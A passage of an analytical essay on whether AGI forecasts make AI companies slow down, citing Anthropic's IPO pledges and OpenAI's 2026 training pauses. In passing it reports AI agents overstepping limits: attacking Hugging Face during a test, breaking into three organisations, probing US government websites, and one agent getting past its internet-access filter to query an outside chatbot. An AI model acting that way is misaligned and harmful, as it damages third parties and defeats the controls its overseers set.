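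So far there has been little sign of such a delay. The Associated Press reported in late September that President Donald Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic made clear in its prospectus that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down alone.

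When the shares began trading, Amodei made a broader promise that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, take as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe, and "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This may be compatible with the prospectus, because a company can refuse to release any model it considers unsafe and still develop safe ones as fast as its rivals do. But Anthropic's new shareholders and $900.9 billion of commitments will make a long delay expensive.

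It isn't certain that a forecast prompted the essay. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic had since disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. Those events gave Amodei a reason to call for caution even if he had expected slow progress. They may also have persuaded readers who would have ignored a forecast.

### Pauses that followed incidents

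OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 after security failures. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September OpenAI halted work again. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models could operate tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

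Both accounts attribute the pauses to something an agent had done, so the pauses are poor evidence that forecasts provoke resistance. A forecast might have made OpenAI's managers or the public take the incidents more seriously, but the company could have responded the same way if nobody had predicted a year for AGI. At fivefold growth, a complete two-week halt would lose about as much time as a 6% increase in compute would save, and the two-week pause in the summer affected only part of OpenAI's training.
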